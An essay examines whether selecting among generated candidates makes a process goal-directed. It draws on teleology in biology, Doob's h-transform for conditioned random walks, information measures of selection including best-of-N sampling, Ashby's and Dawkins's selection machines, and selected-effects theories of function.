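# Does Selecting Among Generated Candidates Make a Process Goal-Seeking? Implicit and Explicit Goals in Computation

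## What does it mean to say that a process has a goal?

A teleological explanation accounts for a thing by what it serves, or for a process by the state toward which it tends. For example, the heart beats to move the blood, and the turtle swims ashore to lay her eggs. Such explanations go back at least to the Greeks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), Plato traced the purposes of living things to a divine craftsman, while Aristotle located them inside the organism. Since Darwin, most accounts have tried to keep teleological explanations without appealing to a divine craftsman. In *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, the evolutionary biologist Ayala (1970) called such explanations indispensable.

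Darwin's theory also drew attention to a kind of process that the word "purpose" fits badly. In natural selection, variants arise without regard to what would help the organism, and the conditions of life determine which ones persist. Trial-and-error learning and many search programs have the same form, as does drawing many answers from a language model (a program that generates text) and keeping the one that passes a check. The results often look purposeful, but it is much less clear whether the purpose belongs to the part that produces the variants, the part that selects among them, both together, or only the result. This is partly because "having a goal" can mean several different things.

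### The trouble with future causes

Taken literally, a teleological explanation has a later event cause an earlier one. A swallow sets off in autumn and reaches a warm country weeks later, so its arrival cannot have caused its departure. Duke University's *Teleology*, a page on which the biologist Daniel McShea presents his own theory, gives the example of an acorn whose growth the future oak seems to guide. Sometimes the goal is never reached. A salmon may swim toward a home stream that has dried up, a case that the philosopher Okasha (2022) raises in *Goal Attributions in Biology* against definitions based on feedback alone. This salmon's journey looks as purposeful as any other's, but the salmon never arrives, so its arrival cannot be the cause.

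The usual replies all find a cause that comes before the effect. When a person walks to the post office to post a letter, the cause is easy to find. It is the wish to post the letter, which exists before the walk. The philosopher Ernest Nagel called this the intentional view. Okasha reports that Nagel thought it hopeless as a general account, because a tadpole turning into a frog has nothing resembling a desire or a belief.

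The biologist Ernst Mayr gave a second reply in *The Idea of Teleology* (1992). He wrote that the objection that future goals cannot direct current events comes from people who lack the concept of a program. The instructions for growing or migrating are already in the organism when the process starts, and they direct it, although the future goal seems to.

The philosopher Larry Wright explained functions by their history instead. In his analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, "the function of X is Z" means that X is there because it does Z, and that Z is a consequence of X's being there. On this view, an animal has a heart now because earlier hearts pumped blood. Theories of "selected effects" build on this idea.

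These replies do not all answer the same question. Natural selection may explain why some bacteria can find food, but, as the Duke University page points out, it does not steer a swimming bacterium. Explaining where a purposeful mechanism came from does not explain how it works from moment to moment.

### Functions and goals

A function is what a part or trait is for, as a heart is for pumping blood. Noses hold up spectacles, but that is a lucky use, not their function. Goal-directedness is a property of behaviour, or of a system that behaves. Such a system tends to reach an end and adjusts when something disturbs it. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, gives the example of a woodpecker hunting for grubs and contrasts it with a pendulum swinging to rest.

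Many things have a function but no goal. Okasha observes that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is, since antlers do not do anything of the right kind. A tea strainer also has a function, catching leaves, but it never adjusts to anything.

When a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two are usually the same. Attracting mates, for example, is both the goal and the function of a bird's courtship dance. But Wright found a case where they seem to differ. Some freshwater plankton rise and sink over the course of the day. By moving artificial lights, an experimenter can show that the plankton keep the light around them roughly constant, and Wright took constant light to be the goal. He thought the function was to maintain their oxygen supply, which varies with sunlight. Okasha corrects the biology (the plankton more likely benefit by avoiding predators)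 but accepts the point that what a behaviour tracks can be different from the benefit that explains why animals have it, even if the two go together. Interfering with a behaviour today can reveal its goal but not its function, which depends on what good the behaviour does or did.

Researchers on animal minds use "goal-directed" more narrowly, for behaviour that comes from a mental representation of the goal. An insect flying toward a lamp would not qualify, though Mayr and Nagel would have counted it. This report uses the broader, behavioural sense for now because it leaves open what is inside the system.

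### Persistence and plasticity

The behavioural sense owes a good deal to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of self-regulation in animals and machines. Norbert Wiener and two colleagues proposed in 1943 that teleological behaviour was simply "purpose controlled by feed-back", and Richard Braithwaite, Gerd Sommerhoff and Nagel turned the idea into definitions over the following decades. Two marks came out of this work. In Nagel's version, which Bedau reports, behaviour is plastic with respect to an end if the system can reach the end by alternative paths or from different starting positions. It is persistent if, within limits, the system adjusts to disturbances that threaten to keep it from the end. (Plasticity is the older term of the two in some tellings; Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, takes it from a work by Braithwaite of 1947.)

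The standard example is the water in mammalian blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When drinking or sweating changes the proportion, both rates adjust to bring it back, whether it is too high or too low.

A person travelling to the post office shows the same marks. In the Duke University page's example, the traveller stops to pick up a newspaper, takes a phone call, finds the road closed, makes a detour and still gets there. McShea calls all of this persistence. By Nagel's wording, the detour is also plasticity because it is an alternative path, and starting from a different place would be plasticity too. Persistence and plasticity overlap in practice, and not every writer draws the line between them in the same place.

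A marble in a bowl has both marks, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side and returns there when nudged. Few people would say the marble has a goal, and if it did, so would nearly every physical process that settles into a stable state. Nagel, following Sommerhoff, tried to rule out such cases by requiring that the variables governing the system be independent, so that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others.

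Bedau goes through several readings of this requirement and finds a counterexample to each.

- Suppose the system must have at least two independent variables. A pendulum on a rubber band, which lengthens and shortens with the temperature, has two.
- Suppose it must have two independent forces that restore the end state. A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath has gravity and magnetism.
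- Suppose the restoring forces must also be coordinated. That excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it excludes the kidneys and muscles as well, because each responds only to the water in the blood and neither responds to the other.
- Suppose the balance between disturbance and correction must come from the way the system is built, and not from the laws of nature alone. The marble's does: smash the bowl and the marble no longer returns.

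Bedau concludes that a definition that leaves out value, or what is good for something, will always include the wrong cases. Okasha instead concludes from similar failures that behaviour alone does not determine which goal a system has, so we should look inside the system, perhaps for a state that represents the goal. If the tadpole, the thermostat and the salmon have nothing inside them that unites them, he is prepared to say that we read goal-directedness into nature and that goal-directed systems are not a unified class.

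I think the two marks are decent evidence of a goal under either conclusion, even though they don't define one. A process that never compensates for anything is a poor candidate for having a goal, and one that repeatedly gets around obstacles deserves a closer look.

### Teleonomy

By the 1950s, biologists saw goal-directed behaviour everywhere in living things, but "teleology" suggested vital forces or an evolutionary process unfolding according to a plan. Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomic" in 1958. He wrote that it would let biologists describe a system as end-directed without "a commitment to Aristotelian teleology as an efficient causal principle". A biologist could still say that the turtle comes ashore to lay eggs, without implying that the egg-laying causes it to come ashore.

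Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, notes that Aristotle never made this mistake, since he kept final causes (what something is for) apart from efficient causes (what brings it about). The psychologist Floyd Allport had already used the word "teleonomic" in 1937 for describing a person's behaviour by the purposes he seems to be carrying out, without any claim about what inside him produces it. Hennig values this separation of description from explanation, since people can agree that a process tends toward an end and still disagree about why.

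Mayr calls a process teleonomic if it has an endpoint at which it stops and a program that guides it there. *Foundational issues of network models in biology* quotes his two conditions on a program, that it is "something material" and that it exists before the process begins. Because the program exists first, the definition doesn't require backwards causation. Requiring a program also excludes processes that merely end, so Mayr would not call the end of a rainstorm its goal. Evolution is excluded too, because no pre-existing program guides a lineage toward what it becomes.

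There are two good objections to Mayr's definition. Hennig complains that it puts an explanation back into a word meant for description. If "teleonomic" means "guided by a program", nobody can discover that a teleonomic process works some other way, because such a process wouldn't count as teleonomic. Okasha thinks that calling the genome a program is at best a metaphor, since genes respond to conditions inside and outside the cell.

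Most of these writers claim that evolution has no goal while the organisms it produces do. This follows almost immediately from Mayr's definition, but defending it on a purely behavioural definition would require examining what a lineage does when something disturbs it.

### Generators, candidates and selectors

To ask such questions about selection in general, we need names for its parts. The generator is whatever produces candidates, and the selector is whatever keeps some of them and discards the rest. Selection requires more candidates than survivors. *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* makes this point about evolution, where organisms must produce many more variants than can persist.

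Someone usually blinks in a family photograph, so the photographer takes thirty frames in a few seconds and keeps one in which every eye is open. The camera is the generator, the frames are the candidates, and the photographer is the selector. This process is a one-pass filter because the selector acts once and doesn't change the generator, so the camera is just as likely to catch blinks the next time it is used.

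Suppose she also wants a better grouping. She picks the best frame, asks everyone to return to those positions with a few small changes, shoots another burst, and repeats this for ten rounds. This is cumulative selection, because each round starts from the frame picked in the previous one. It can produce arrangements that a single burst would be very unlikely to contain.

With one press of the button, a phone can take thirty frames, score each for open eyes, save the highest scorer and delete the rest. This is an example of search, a procedure that generates candidates internally, scores them against a standard and outputs the best it has found. The user sees only the saved picture and may never learn that there were others.

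None of these arrangements is much like the blood-water system, which, like a thermostat, is a controller. It steers a single course of events by sensing and correcting, without generating alternatives to choose among. The classic definitions of goal-directedness developed around controllers, so we should expect some difficulty applying them to generators and selectors.

Now ask whether the photograph-taking has the goal of getting everyone's eyes open.

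The camera, which generates the candidates, has a function but no goal, since it fires at the same rate whether or not anyone's eyes are open. The photographer, who selects among them, plainly has a goal, because she wants open eyes and knows that she does. If the phone's scoring software made the selection instead, the answer would be harder, because it would depend on what it takes for a program to have a goal. Whether the whole arrangement has a goal depends on what happens after a bad burst. If the photographer shoots again until she has a good frame, she and the camera together show persistence, and they would also show plasticity by doing the same with a different family in a different room. If she goes home with whatever she got, the arrangement corrects nothing. The resulting photograph can have a purpose, such as display on a mantelpiece, but it doesn't pursue anything.

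For evolution, the usual answers are nearly the reverse. The environment does the selecting, and it has no goals. On the view that Pittendrigh and Mayr defended, the process as a whole has no goal either. The living animals that evolution produces do have goals.

The generator is harder to classify. Organisms generate variants by reproducing, which takes metabolic work, and *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* describes that work as directed toward reproduction. The organisms are therefore goal-directed toward making offspring, but nothing in them has to favour the variants that will survive. So when we ask whether the generator has a goal, we also have to specify which goal we mean.

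## What does selection do to the outputs of a generator that has no goal?

The camera in the family photograph example has no goal, but every picture chosen for the mantelpiece shows open eyes. The same effect is simple enough to calculate with a coin.

### A walk of four steps

A counter starts at 0 and moves up one place each time a fair coin lands heads and down one each time it lands tails. Four tosses give sixteen equally likely walks. If we keep only the walks that end at +2, four remain, because such a walk has to go up three times and down once. With U for up and D for down, they are UUUD, UUDU, UDUU and DUUU.

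Someone who saw only the survivors might well think something was steering them. They all reach the same place, by four different routes. Three of the routes start with a step up, even though the coin was fair, and the fourth starts with a step down and then goes up three times in a row. The survivors therefore show plasticity and what looks like persistence, the two marks of goal-directed behaviour.

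However, the generator never corrects for an earlier step. After a first step down, the coin still comes up heads half the time. Eight of the sixteen walks start with a step down, and seven of them never reach +2. The filter discards those seven and keeps the eighth, which happened to go up on all three remaining steps.

Conditioning means working out probabilities only among the cases that meet some condition. The chance that the first step is up is 1/2 among all the walks, but 3/4 among the walks that end at +2, because a first step up makes that ending more likely. The end of a walk has no influence on its beginning, though it can seem to when we read only the surviving records. The link between early and late steps comes from the filter, which acts after all the steps are over.

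### Building the filter into the steps

A different generator can produce the same walks without discarding any. The state of an unfinished walk is its position and the number of steps taken. Let h be the probability that the filter will accept a walk in that state if fair tosses supply the remaining steps.

At the start, h is 4/16, or 1/4. After a first step up, two of the remaining three steps must be up, so h rises to 3/8. After a first step down, all three must be up, so h falls to 1/8. Coghi and Garrahan (2025), in *Self-interacting processes via Doob conditioning*, calculate such values backwards from the end. A finished walk has an h of 1 if it ended in the right place and 0 if it didn't. The h of any earlier state is the average of h over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. At the start, this is half of 3/8 plus half of 1/8, which equals 1/4.

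Now replace the fair coin with one whose bias changes during the walk, according to this rule:

new probability of a step = old probability × (h after the step ÷ h before the step)

The rule gives a first step up a probability of 1/2 × (3/8 ÷ 1/4) = 3/4, the same as among the survivors. If the first step was down, the second is up with probability 1/2 × (1/4 ÷ 1/8) = 1.

| Steps taken | Position | h | New probability of a step up |
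|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | +1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| 1 | −1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 2 | +2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 3 | +3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The table leaves out states such as −2 after two steps, where h is zero and which the new coin never reaches.

This rule is called Doob's h-transform. It gives each walk the same probability that the walk has among those that pass the filter. A walk's probability under the rule is the product of its four new step probabilities. Each intermediate h cancels because it appears once as a multiplier and once as a divisor, which leaves the original 1/16 times the final h divided by the initial h. The result is 1/16 × (1 ÷ 1/4) = 1/4 for a walk that ends at +2 and zero for any other walk.

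This argument also applies beyond coins. Coghi and Garrahan give it for Markov chains in general, which are processes where the probability of each next step depends only on the present state. *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to derive the same kind of transform for processes that change continuously.

Many other generators would also end at +2 every time, including one that only prints UUUD. Of these, Doob's transform changes the original process the least, as Coghi and Garrahan explain. It removes the failures and keeps the successes in their original proportions.

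For the four-step walk, the rule is that a counter at n with m steps left goes up next with probability ½ × (1 + (2 − n)/m). The bias is the distance still to go divided by the number of steps left. Coghi and Garrahan obtain the matching formula for walks that must finish back at zero, and they describe it as a random walk with a time-dependent force. In such a walk, a counter at +10 with twenty steps left goes down with probability 3/4. The formula accurately describes what happens if someone makes many series of 100 fair tosses and keeps only those with equal numbers of heads and tails, roughly one in thirteen. It describes equally well a controller that an engineer might design to return a counter to zero, or at least something quite similar.

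A filter can also select on the whole route. Suppose it keeps only the walks that finish at zero and never go below it. Coghi and Garrahan's formula for this case adds a push away from zero that weakens with height. A surviving walk at zero always goes up, and one at height 1 with many steps left goes up about three times in four. The surviving walks seem to avoid a dangerous edge, although the coin flips that generated them did not depend on height.

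### Same records, different machinery

The filter and the guided generator give every walk the same probability, so we can't tell them apart from any number of finished walks, but we can by interfering with a walk in progress. If we force the first step down in each, the guided generator always goes up three times and ends at +2. The fair coin that supplies the filter is still equally likely to go up or down at each step, so it reaches +2 one time in eight.

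If the filter keeps drawing until a walk passes, the system still delivers a walk that ends at +2, but it now goes through eight walks on average instead of four. The generator and filter together compensate for the interference by using more candidates, although no single walk compensates for it.

The two arrangements also need different information. The filter only needs to check where a finished walk ended, and the fair coin needs no information, not even a record of its earlier tosses. The guided generator needs the current position, the number of steps left and the h of each state it might enter next. Coghi and Garrahan make the general point that a condition on the running totals turns a memoryless coin into a process whose next toss depends on the tally so far. The guided generator therefore uses information about the end at every step, while in the filtered arrangement only the selector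 uses it.

The filter is simple, but it wastes candidates. If it accepts a fraction w of them, it needs 1/w candidates on average for each one it keeps, so a filter that accepts one in a million discards nearly a million for each one it keeps. Coghi and Garrahan call this way of producing the conditioned walks "highly inefficient" and, in many cases, impossible in practice.

The guided generator discards nothing, but it requires computing h. This is easy for a walk of 100 steps, because there are only 5,151 combinations of time and position, compared with 2^100 possible walks. It is much harder for most processes of interest. *Conditioning continuous-time Markov processes by guiding* (2021) notes that an exact h often requires transition probabilities that nobody can calculate, and replaces them with an approximation. *ENCORE* (2026) describes the same problem in diffusion models, which turn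 random noise into an output step by step. The exact h at any step is an average over everything the model might still do, which is intractable to compute. A generator guided by an approximate h generally does not match the filter's output unless something else corrects the difference.

Neither method can produce an output that the original generator never produces. A walk of four steps can't end at +3, because an even number of steps always leaves the counter on an even number. A filter for +3 would run forever, and the guided version couldn't start, since h would be zero everywhere.

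### How much has the selector done?

One bit of selection halves the possibilities. The four-step filter keeps a quarter of the walks, so it supplies 2 bits. In general, a filter that accepts a fraction w supplies log2(1/w) bits.

Keeping one candidate out of N supplies at most log2 N bits of information, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single out one item among N. It can supply much less, and it supplies none if the candidates are all alike or the selector picks at random. Biologists can measure selection in the same unit. According to *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, selection accumulates 2 bits at each site in a DNA sequence where it fixes one particular nucleotide out of the four.

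A second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the selected outputs with the generator's ordinary ones. It is the average, over the selected outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability after selection to its probability before. Selection raised the probability of each surviving walk from 1/16 to 1/4, so the divergence is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits, so this is again 2 bits. The machine that prints only UUUD has a divergence of 4 bits, though it reaches +2 no more reliably than the guided coin does.

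The result for the walk is one case of a general formula. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that if a process draws candidates until one meets a threshold, the divergence is ln(1/w) and the average number of draws is 1/w. They mainly study "best-of-N", a procedure common with language models that draws a fixed number N of candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. They prove that ln N − (N − 1)/N, which many earlier papers gave as the exact divergence for best-of-N, is only an upper bound.

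With N = 16, the bound is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (2.65 bits), which is less than the 4 bits that a choice among sixteen could supply. It falls short because in about 36 per cent of batches, none of the sixteen candidates is in the top sixteenth of what the generator can produce. A filter that rejected every candidate outside that top sixteenth would also need sixteen draws on average, but it would supply the full 4 bits.

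The true divergence can be far below the bound. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a generator with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. More draws make the better output more certain, but the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the bound grows without limit. For the four-step walk, drawing sixteen walks and keeping one that ends at +2, if there is one, gives a divergence of about 1.32 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39 for that standard.

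These numbers measure how far selection has shifted the outputs, whatever the standard. Keeping the walks that end at −2 also shifts them by 2 bits, and so does keeping four walks chosen in advance by lottery.

### Ashby's source of all the answers

In 1956 the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made selection the basis of a theory of problem-solving. His paper *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* starts by remarking that a random sequence, if it is long enough, contains all the answers. For example, a doodling child might write cos²x + sin²x = 1 by chance. If each of the equation's thirteen symbols is one of fifty possible signs, 73 binary digits are enough to encode it. By Ashby's calculation, the left and right turns of colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce those 73 digits more than a hundred thousand times a second.

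Spelling out the answer does not make the air a mathematician, because it spells out everything else as well. The child would just as readily write that the sum is 2. With some mathematical experience he stops doing so and becomes, in Ashby's phrase, "not more but less productive". On this view, solving a problem is a matter of appropriate selection, and a machine could do it by passing the output of a random source through a device that keeps only the answer.

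Ashby expected the objection that such a machine can select only what its designer made it select, and so can do no more than the designer can. He replied that selection can happen in two stages. A man who chooses between the only two plumbers he knows makes a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds the plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits. Similarly, a gardener chooses only the sieve, and the sieve then selects the stones.

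The gain in the plumber example depends on earlier work, because the secretary uses a directory that somebody had to compile. Without it, she could only dial at random. But Ashby's argument depends only on the fact that a designer can specify a test without knowing what will pass it.

Ashby's homeostat had four boxes of components that acted on one another, and four needles. Whenever the needles failed to stay at their central positions, the machine changed the conditions inside the boxes, using settings from a table of random numbers. There were about 300,000 possible combinations, and Ashby hadn't worked out which would keep the needles steady. When the machine found one that did, the changes stopped. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* describes the general design as one system that generates alternatives and another that selects among them by a criterion from outside.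 In the homeostat, the table of random numbers supplied the alternatives but did not specify where the needles should be. If the homeostat had a goal, it was in the test and the feedback loop, and any other table of random numbers would have worked as well.

The scheme's weakness is the time it takes. Ashby considered a problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values. Testing complete combinations could take 100^1000 trials, too many to run at any speed. If the machine can test each component independently, it needs at most 100,000 trials, which take little more than a day at one per second. In the best case, each test rules out half of the remaining possibilities, so the number of tests grows only as the logarithm of the number of possibilities.

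### One pass or many

In 1986 the biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated this gap with a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". The line has 28 characters, so 26 capital letters and a space allow 27^28 strings of that length, about 10^40. A one-pass filter that accepts only the whole line has to supply 133 bits in one step, and a random typist would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to produce the line.

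Dawkins's program used cumulative selection instead. It started with one random string, copied it repeatedly with occasional errors, picked the copy most like the line, and copied that one in the same way. In the three runs he reported, it reached the line in 43, 64 and 41 generations.

The copying errors are as random in the last generation as in the first. But each generation starts from the previous winner, so the 133 bits can accumulate over many generations. If each generation had 100 copies, for example, each choice could supply at most 6.6 bits, and the program would need at least about twenty generations on average to reach the line.

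*There's plenty of time for evolution* (2010) analyses a simpler guessing game. After each round, the player learns which letters of a hidden word are correct, keeps those and guesses the rest again. For a word of 20,000 letters from an alphabet of 40, this takes about 390 rounds on average, whereas guessing the whole word afresh each time takes on the order of 40^20,000 rounds. Dawkins's program, as he describes it, does not lock correct letters in place. A copying error can spoil a correct letter, but a copy with a spoiled letter usually loses to a copy without one.

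Both procedures are fast because a partly correct string gets partial credit. If Dawkins's program had recognised only the perfect line and treated all other strings as equally bad, its choices would have been arbitrary, the string would have drifted, and the search would have been about as hopeless as random typing. The count of matching letters plays a role similar to that of h in the guided generator, since it indicates which unfinished strings are promising. Ashby made the related point that search is much easier when similar candidates have similar values. He thought that evolution would have been far slower if this continuity were not common in nature.

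The program resembles evolution least in its fixed target. Dawkins typed in the line before the run began, so the selector explicitly contained the goal. As he warned readers, evolution has no distant target, and natural selection favours whatever survives and reproduces better at the time. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) also treats a single target phrase as a simplification. It suggests that a model could accept any sensible English phrase of the right length, though such a model would be much harder to analyse. The program shows that cumulative selection can find in a few dozen generations what a one-pass filter would almost certainly never find. It doesn't show that a lineage in nature is heading for anything, or that nature offers a series of small improvements leading to any particular organ.

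Even so, the history of a run looks like the pursuit of a goal. If someone scrambled ten letters of the string in generation 30, the correct letters would return in later generations. The whole cycle of copying, comparing and choosing is therefore persistent in the full sense, which a single surviving walk never was. Without the comparison, the copying would continue exactly as before, but the phrase would degrade into nonsense. So a selected record, whether from one pass or many, can show the marks of goal-directedness even when the generator has no goal. To find out whether a generator is directed toward the end that its outputs reach, one must examine the candidates that the selector rejected, or interfere with the generator and see whether it adjusts.

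## Does being selected give a thing a purpose?

Filtering the coin's walks gave neither the coin nor any surviving walk a goal. But a thing can have a function without having a goal. A heart does, and many philosophers think it has its function because selection favoured earlier hearts that pumped. If so, other things that a selector keeps, such as a photograph or one line of a program's output, may get a function in the same way.

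### Wright's two clauses

The idea owes most to a 1973 article by Larry Wright. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits the article with reorienting the debate and treats much of the next twenty years' work as refining Wright's account. On that account, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there.

The "because" clause rules out lucky effects, such as a nose holding up spectacles. Wright meant "because" in its ordinary causal sense, so the clause covers both a heart, which exists through natural selection, and a light switch, which someone installed for what it does.

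The need for the "consequence" clause is less obvious. Wright's example was oxygen, which is in the blood because it combines with haemoglobin, the protein that carries it. Combining with haemoglobin is how the oxygen gets into the blood, but it isn't what the oxygen is for. The oxygen is there to release energy from food, which it does as a result of being in the blood.

Even together, the clauses are too broad. Critics often cite a stick that floats down a stream, catches on a rock and creates a backwash, which then holds it against the rock. The stick satisfies both clauses, because the backwash is a consequence of the stick's being there and the stick is still there because it creates the backwash. But few people would say that the stick is there in order to create a backwash. González de Prado and Saborido (2023) conclude more generally in *Biological Purposes Beyond Natural Selection*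 that a thing can exist because of an effect without existing for the sake of that effect.

One difference between the stick and the heart is that nothing selected the stick. *"Why" Functions* (1987), a dissertation from the University of Pittsburgh, treats selection as one way to satisfy the "because" clause. An effect helps explain why an item is there if something selected the item from a variety of options because it has that effect. In the usual story, there were no alternatives to the stick, and it just happened to catch.

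### Selected effects

In the 1980s Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander built selection into the definition. On their theories, the function of a trait is whatever its ancestors did that made selection favour them. The biologist Tim Caro and his colleagues argue, for example, that a zebra's stripes keep biting flies away. If they are right, striped zebras once left more offspring than plainer ones because the stripes deterred flies, and today's zebras have stripes partly for that reason. (Philosophers disagree about whether selection explains why an individual zebra has stripes or only why stripes are common.)

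Appealing to history also explains how things can malfunction. A heart in cardiac arrest isn't pumping, and a malformed one may never have pumped, but both are for pumping. The malformed heart is a problem for Wright's wording, since it can't be there because *it* pumps. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, explains how newer theories avoid the problem. On these theories, a heart's function depends on what earlier hearts did, while its ability to perform that function depends on its present condition. Things can even have a function that most of them never perform. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, repeats Millikan's example of sperm, which are for fertilising eggs although most never do.

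The same history separates functions from accidental effects. Every heart that pumped also thumped, so selection made both traits more common. But only the pumping helped the animals, so only the pumping explains why such hearts spread.

The philosopher Elliott Sober gave this distinction its usual form in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), using the example of a toy tube. Partitions divide the tube into levels, and the holes in them get smaller toward the bottom. The tube contains balls of several sizes, and all the balls of one size have the same colour. The smallest are green. Shaking the tube lets only the green balls reach the bottom. Sober called this selection *of* green balls, because they are the objects that get through, and selection *for* small size, because that is the property that gets them through. Their colour makes no difference, since small balls painted red would still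 reach the bottom.

Evolving Thoughts' *Does teleology hang on in Venice?* (2010) rejects the distinction. It argues that every physical difference makes some causal difference, so when we name one trait as the trait selected for, we are mostly describing our own interests. This is a fair concern about wild populations, where two traits may always occur together and nobody can change one to test its effect separately. But the argument fails for the toy, where colour makes no difference to which balls fall, regardless of our interests.

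The toy shows that "selection for" a property, in Sober's sense, doesn't by itself give that property a purpose. The green balls are at the bottom because they are small, but their smallness isn't *for* getting to the bottom in the way that a heart is for pumping. "Selection for" describes what caused the result, and inferring a purpose from that cause requires a further argument.

### Crystals and pebbles

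The reasoning about hearts does not depend on genes. A rat that tries various things in a cage comes to press a lever because earlier presses delivered food. The immune system produces antibodies in a vast number of shapes and multiplies the ones that fit an invader. Several selected-effects theorists accept that such processes create functions too. In 1993 the philosopher Paul Griffiths made the general claim that "where there is selection there is teleology".

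Bedau (1991), in *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?*, tested claims of this kind on clay. Clay crystals grow from seeds, and fragments of a crystal can seed new ones that share its peculiarities. Some kinds multiply faster than others. The crystals therefore have variation, something like inheritance, and unequal rates of reproduction, which are the standard ingredients of natural selection, and they would have them even in a world without life. Unless Millikan's and Neander's theories add a further condition, they imply that any feature that helps a crystal multiply has the function of doing so, which most people find hard to believe. Kenneth Schaffner (1993) imagined an even odder case, a machine that copies ball bearings and makes more copies of the smoother ones.

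Justine Kingsbury's 2008 example involves no reproduction. Waves wear away the soft rocks on a beach until only hard ones remain. A hard pebble is still there because it withstands the waves, and it withstands them as a result of being there, so it satisfies both of Wright's clauses. It is also an instance of Griffiths's claim, if "selection" means only that some things last and others don't. It doesn't satisfy Millikan's and Neander's theories, because it didn't inherit its hardness from an earlier pebble.

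The stick is a similar case once we consider the other sticks. Hundreds may float past the rock before one has the right shape to produce the right backwash. The stream has then sorted sticks by shape, much as the waves sorted pebbles by hardness, so it would be strange to attribute a purpose in only one of the two cases.

### Reproduction or competition

Requiring reproduction excludes the pebbles and the stick but not the crystals and the ball bearings, which do multiply. It also excludes some cases where it seems right to say that a thing has a function.

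Garson's main example of such a case comes from the brain. Most of the relevant cells in a kitten's visual cortex respond to both eyes. In the 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel found that if a kitten could see with only one eye from birth, within months most of these cells responded to that eye alone. Apparently the connections from the working eye drive out the others. Disuse alone can't explain the change, because a kitten deprived of sight in both eyes keeps cells that respond to both. These connections, called synapses, don't reproduce but only last or disappear. Even so, a neuroscientist can properly explain why a cell has synapses from one eye and not the other by saying that those synapses carry visual information.

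Garson considers the reproduction requirement arbitrary. People accept selected-effects theories because these explain why a trait is there, separate functions from accidents and allow for malfunction, and the theories can do all three for the surviving synapse as well as for the heart. He therefore defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or retention within a population. Biologists are interested in retention without reproduction for other reasons too. Thomas (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, lists microbial communities and tumours among the systems that persist without clearly reproducing at the relevant level.

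The words "within a population" are meant to exclude the pebbles. In a population, what one member does affects the chances of another. One pebble's survival makes no difference to how long its neighbour lasts, so the pebbles are a mere collection. Garson thinks the same is true of the ball bearings and the crystals. For the crystals, though, it depends on how they grow. If they grow in one pool and use up the same dissolved minerals, each one slows the growth of the rest, so they form a population.

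Neander put a harder case to him. Suppose that the rocks lie in a pile and the waves grind them together, so that the hard ones help to wear down the soft ones. Now they do affect one another. Garson's answer uses a measure called linkage, which he takes from the philosopher John Matthewson:

linkage = pairs that affect each other ÷ all possible pairs

Ten rocks stacked in rows of four, three, two and one have 18 touching pairs out of 45, so their linkage is 0.4. The nerve endings that compete for a single muscle fibre in a newborn rat have a linkage close to 1, because if one succeeds, all the others fail. Garson suggests that a population might need a linkage well above 0.5, though he admits that any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. Being a population could instead be a matter of degree, in which case the rocks would have very little function.

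This answer has trouble with smaller piles. If three rocks all touch one another, all three possible pairs are linked, so the linkage is 1. Their hardness would then have a function, while the same hardness in a pile of ten would have little or none. Requiring a larger group wouldn't help, because that would also exclude nerve endings, only a few of which compete for each muscle fibre. In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) still requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing, but concedes that his earlier statement of the theory created new problems.

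It is also unclear why competition should matter to purpose. A pebble's hardness explains its survival equally well whether or not the pebble grinds down its neighbours. Garson objected to the reproduction requirement as arbitrary, and his own condition is open to much the same objection unless there is a reason for it other than that it excludes certain cases.

### Good for whom?

Bedau's appeal to value offers another way to exclude all the troublesome cases. If a function has to be good for something, crystals and pebbles don't qualify, because multiplying does a crystal no good and neither does lasting for a pebble.

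It is hard to say what "good for" means. If surviving and multiplying are enough, then whatever makes a crystal multiply is good for the crystal, and the crystal is again a counterexample. If only living things can have a good, then perhaps the account excludes the crystal because it isn't alive, and doesn't need the notion of value. A theorist who distrusts talk of value could simply require that the selected trait belong to a living thing. The account must also allow a behaviour to benefit something other than the animal that performs it. The parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* makes infected rodents seek out cats, which eat them and so enable the parasite to reproduce. Capraru takes the function of this behaviour to be spreading the parasite, though it is bad for the rodent.

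González de Prado and Saborido think that teleology needs only a thin kind of value. A successful murder is good as an attempt at murder because it meets the standard for such attempts, even if nobody approves of it. They compare selection to a game that the players have made up, in which a move is good if the players treat it as good. The comparison helps with selectors that respond to what they select, but less with the beach, since waves don't treat a pebble as a success or a failure in anything like the way players treat a move.

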